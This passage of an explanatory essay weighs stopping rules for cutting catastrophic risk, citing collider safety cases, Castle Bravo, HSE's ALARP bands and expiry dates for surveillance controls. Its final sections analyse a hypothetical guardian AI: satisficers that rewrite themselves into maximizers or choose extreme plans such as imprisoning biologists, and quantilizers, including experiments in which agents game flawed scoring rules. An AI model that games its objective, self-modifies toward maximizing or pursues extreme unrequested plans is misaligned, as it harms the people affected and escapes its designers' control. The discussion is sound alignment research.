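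The case for RHIC did have a gap. It relied on the long survival of planets and stars, but observers can exist only where their own planet and star have survived, so they would see much the same record even if catastrophes were common. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out and corrected for it. Their corrected bound on the risk was below 10⁻¹² per year, so the conclusion held, but nobody could have known that until they had done the calculation.

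In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1 March 1954, the error did matter. The designers at Los Alamos expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Their model left out the contribution of lithium-7 in the bomb's fuel, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and contaminated a Japanese fishing boat so badly that one of the crew died. The designers were expert physicists who understood the relevant theory and knew the stakes. Rechecking their arithmetic would not have helped, because it didn't include the missing reaction. A protector's model of attackers is even more likely to leave something out, because attackers look for what the protector has missed.

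Some published figures leave all this out. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a number, though the physics may well be right.

An error in a middling risk estimate could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher, but an estimate close to zero has almost no room to fall. A harder objection to answer is that this reasoning forbids everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for the pencil to do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal. Universal surveillance is different because there are plausible ways for disaster to follow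 either with it or without it. Demanding proof of safety therefore can't decide between the two.

Several independent arguments for the same conclusion can lower the floor. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider had three arguments against a black hole disaster, each meant to hold even if the earlier ones failed. If a protector has two independent arguments, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million, and the floor drops to 10⁻⁸. If a tenth of each argument's failures come from a shared assumption, the floor drops only to about 10⁻⁶.

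This makes checking a cheap way to reduce risk. If independent reviewers find and fix enough mistakes to lower the chance of error from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, they remove 9 × 10⁻⁶ of risk per year, the same amount as the fourth cut. A review might cost millions of dollars, whereas Bostrom's wearable tags would cost $1.12 trillion a year.

Reviewers can still miss a danger that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. It proposes that teams of writers keep inventing detailed scenarios while insurance underwriters separately estimate each one's likelihood and cost. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In a 2024 exercise, the government asked them to price a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium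 from a particular street corner in Atlanta. Such work makes the list of dangers more complete, but adding scenarios can raise the calculated risk even when nothing in the world has changed. Separate underwriters help limit this problem because they can give a vivid but implausible story a very low probability.

### Why the controls keep growing

A protector ordered to prove that the risk is close to zero can't succeed, because proving it from experience would take millions of years and analysis can't establish a risk below a certain level. But it can always show that it has added another control. Neither a quiet decade nor an attempted attack gives it a reason to remove one, because the controls seem to be working in the first case and too weak in the second.

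This can happen without any bad intentions. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes how the government introduced compulsory licences for companies that run certain adventure activities after a canoeing accident killed four young people in Lyme Bay in 1993. The consultation paper had noted that deaths were historically rare and that licensing was normally for high-risk work such as making explosives or running nuclear plants, but the public wanted the licences anyway. That may have been a reasonable choice for children's safety, but a protector responding to public fear of mass death would face far stronger pressure.

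Several signs suggest that a protector has stopped weighing its controls and is merely accumulating them:

- Its target is lower than any record or argument could confirm.
- It uses upper bounds on the risk as if they were estimates.
- It tightens the controls after an attempted attack and never loosens them after a quiet period.
- Officials can lose their jobs over a missed attack but not over a useless control.
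- New threats join the list, and nobody has the job of striking old ones off.
- Its accounts leave out the risk that the controls create.

### Comparing stopping rules

The economist's rule is to stop when the marginal cost of the next cut equals its benefit. The fourth cut is worth $13.50 per person per year, so the rule accepts a cheap method, such as inspecting a few hundred suppliers, and rejects tags at $140. But the rule is only as reliable as the risk estimate, and officials who want the tags need only argue that the risk is just over ten times as high.

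Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sorts risks into three bands, using published thresholds for one person's yearly chance of death. A risk above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, or 1 in 1,000 for workers, is unacceptable whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons. A risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable", and HSE doesn't usually require further reductions. A risk between these limits is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means that whoever creates it must keep reducing it until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

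In the invented example, each person's chance of dying is 15 per cent of the residual risk.

| Tenfold cuts made | Each person's yearly chance of death | Band |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 670 | Unacceptable |
| 1 | 1 in 6,700 | Unacceptable |
| 2 | 1 in 67,000 | Tolerable if ALARP |
| 3 | 1 in 670,000 | Tolerable if ALARP |
| 4 | 1 in 6.7 million | Broadly acceptable |

On this test the first two cuts are compulsory at almost any price, the next two depend on their cost, and a fifth is unnecessary. Whether the fourth is required depends on what "grossly disproportionate" means. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document for inspectors of major chemical sites, mentions a suggested ceiling of ten. A company would then have to spend up to ten times the value of the benefit when a risk is close to unacceptable, and a smaller multiple when the risk is lower. After three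 cuts the risk is near the bottom of the middle band, so the multiple should be small. Even a multiple of ten would justify only $135 per person per year, slightly less than the cost of the tags, even without counting the loss of liberty.

These bands don't take into account how many people die together. HSE has a separate limit for that, under which the risk from a single industrial site is intolerable if it has more than a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of causing an accident that kills 50 or more people. The guidance for inspectors assumes that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion as the death toll rises. Extended to 1.2 billion deaths, the limit would be about 8 × 10⁻¹² per year, more than five tenfold cuts beyond the fourth. HSE meant the limit for industrial sites, and nobody proposes using it this way. The two answers differ because the second counts everyone exposed, which is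 also why Kent's ceiling was extremely low.

Regulators won't necessarily stop at published thresholds. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) described an overly conservative, process-driven culture in British nuclear regulation, and recommended that the government decide how much risk is tolerable instead of leaving this to individual regulators. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) accepted that the system had become overly cautious. According to a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, ministers will define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation. A government that wants more nuclear power has a reason to find its regulators too strict, so this is only moderate evidence that regulators applying the test come to demand too much risk reduction.

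A fixed acceptable risk is easier to apply, because the protector only has to bring the risk down to the limit. With a limit of 10⁻⁵ per year, the protector in the example stops after the third cut. With a limit of 10⁻⁶, it has to watch everyone, even if the cost is a hundred times the benefit. If the limit is below the floor set by possible errors in the argument, the protector can never stop, because it can't honestly claim to have met the limit.

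Kent argues that people should agree on such limits before a risky experiment is due, in a debate that includes experts with no stake in the experiment. Anyone who sets the limit after seeing the risk estimate can easily choose one that the estimate meets. For example, in the first version of their safety report on the RHIC collider, one group of physicists wrote that bounds as high as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error" against destroying the Earth. They dropped the phrase after Kent criticized it, but by Kent's account the government had already approved the collider, partly based on the original report.

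Warrants make the authorities justify a control again for each person they want to watch, and expiry dates make them justify it again every few years, but neither sets a level of risk.

Of these rules, a warrant requirement makes the last cut most difficult. A judge lets the police watch somebody because of evidence about that person, but most of the danger that remains after the third cut comes from people about whom nobody has any evidence. Requiring such evidence for each person therefore rules out universal monitoring, which means some lone attackers will go unnoticed. A court order that covers nearly everybody, like those behind the NSA's phone records programme, defeats the purpose of requiring a warrant.

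Expiry dates allow the last tenfold cut in risk, but only temporarily. If legislators have an 80 per cent chance of renewing a control every five years, it lasts 25 years on average. If renewal becomes routine and the chance rises to 99 per cent, the average rises to 500 years. Reviewers can examine the control's false alarms, its abuses and its performance against staged attacks, though they can't judge it by the absence of catastrophes. They can also ask whether a vaccine or another defence has made the control unnecessary. HSE likewise expects periodic reviews of tolerable risks, in case new knowledge or techniques change what is practicable.

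The voting rules for renewing a control matter as much as its expiry date. The European Union's exemption for message scanning came back after it lapsed, even though more votes were cast against it than for it. An expiry date is a much better safeguard if the control ends unless a majority votes to continue it.

I would expect a sensible protector to combine these rules.

Decision-makers can compare a control's cost and benefit to decide whether to introduce it, and they can set an expiry date so that the control can lapse if their estimate was wrong.

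### A guardian AI that settles for enough

A guardian AI also needs a stopping rule. If its goal is to make the risk as small as possible, it never has a reason to stop. An obvious alternative is a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan that meets a set threshold. If the threshold were a residual risk below 10⁻⁵ per year, for example, the guardian wouldn't need to make the fourth cut.

However, the threshold doesn't restrict how the risk is reduced. Inspecting DNA suppliers and imprisoning every biologist might both bring the risk below 10⁻⁵, and a satisficer has no reason to prefer the first. *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a 2011 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the extreme plan may even be easier. A maximizer does at least as well as a satisficer on the measure it maximizes, so a satisficer that can rewrite its own code can reach its threshold simply by turning itself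 into a maximizer.

One reader of the post described a case in which a satisficer can reach her target only by becoming a maximizer. Sally, who wants an expected nine paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she gets ten if she turns them down. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5. If she became a maximizer before the toss, she would turn down the nine to get ten, which would raise her expected total to nine.

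Other readers objected that a satisficer might prefer modest plans, because seizing power provokes resistance, and that the result depends on how one defines satisficing. They have a point, since the argument shows that a satisficer may choose an extreme plan but not that it probably will. But a guardian's designers need stronger assurance than that, and they can't list in advance every extreme plan they would need to forbid.

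Capping the goal leads to a different problem. The post mentions an agent that wants a fixed number of paperclips and obsessively counts the ones it already has. A guardian that wants to be certain that the risk is below its limit could similarly keep adding sensors, because it can never be certain.

### Sampling from ordinary actions

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. The agent's designers start with a base distribution, which gives the probability that an ordinary actor, such as a competent official, would take each possible action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal and keeps the best fraction *q* of the distribution. It then picks one of those actions at random, favoring the ones an ordinary actor would be more likely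 to take.

This puts a limit on the harm. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability that an ordinary actor takes action *a*. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of *q*, so to make their probabilities add up to 1 it divides each of them by *q*. Every other action gets a probability of zero. The quantilizer's probability *Q*(*a*) therefore satisfies

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*

for every action. If *h*(*a*) is the harm that an action does, and is never negative, multiplying both sides by it and adding up all the actions gives

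Σ *Q*(*a*)*h*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *D*(*a*)*h*(*a*)

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the ordinary level. If an ordinary official has a 10⁻⁶ chance of choosing a disastrous act, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has at most a 10⁻⁴ chance. It reaches that limit only if every disastrous act ranks in the top 1 per cent, which could happen if the designers wrote the goal badly.

A smaller *q* gives better plans but a weaker guarantee. The next table shows the improvement in standard deviations, assuming that the quality of ordinary actions follows a bell curve.

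| Fraction *q* | Average quality above the ordinary | Highest chance of a disastrous act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.001 | 3.4 | 10⁻³ |

Each tenfold reduction in *q* improves the plans less than the one before but allows ten times as much harm, so choosing *q* also requires weighing the marginal improvement against the additional harm allowed.

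The limit also applies only to each choice separately. A guardian that makes 100 separate choices a year with *q* = 0.01 could have almost a 1 in 100 chance of a disastrous act each year, which is as high as the risk before any cuts. If a disaster takes two consecutive steps, the combination can become 10,000 times as likely as it is among ordinary actors. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. A guardian could instead choose a whole year's plan at once, but a 10⁻⁴ chance of disaster would still be ten times the risk left after the third cut.

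*When to use quantilization* explains that the guarantee also holds only if actions may be much worse than they look but not much better. Suppose that ordinary officials unknowingly cause huge harm sometimes and unknowingly prevent as much at other times. Their behaviour looks safe on balance, but a quantilizer might keep the harmful actions and discard the helpful ones. In that case, only copying the officials exactly has any guarantee. According to the post, this mix of hidden harms and benefits is the realistic assumption for a fully general, autonomous task. Quantilization therefore suits a guardian with a narrow job, such as setting the rules for screening DNA orders, better than one that polices the world.

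Experiments so far have used simple games. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, trained agents on three games with flawed scoring rules. In a pinball game, for example, an agent that maximized its score trapped the ball between two bumpers and left it bouncing. Quantilizers achieved the designer's actual goal better than maximizers did in all three games. But in two of them, quantilizers did somewhat worse than an agent that imitated human players. They clearly beat the imitator only in the third game, where the theory offered no guarantee.

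The restriction that makes a quantilizer safe also makes it very unlikely to do what ordinary actors almost never do. Suppose that one official in a billion would order universal monitoring. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer orders it with a probability of at most 1 in 10 million, even if it calculates that nothing else can achieve the fourth cut. If no official would ever order it, the probability is zero. Its designers could loosen this restriction by lowering *q* to one in a billion, but the limit on the probability of a disastrous act would then be above 1 and so give no protection. The earlier cuts are much easier for a quantilizer, because officials already propose treaties, supplier inspections and vaccines.

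What counts as ordinary depends on whose behaviour the designers use. American officials have collected the phone records of nearly all customers of some phone companies, so a base distribution drawn from security agencies would make mass surveillance far more likely than one drawn from health departments. MIRI expects a quantilizer to avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer as long as doing so would be bizarre under the base distribution, but it becomes less bizarre as officials delegate more work to AI agents.
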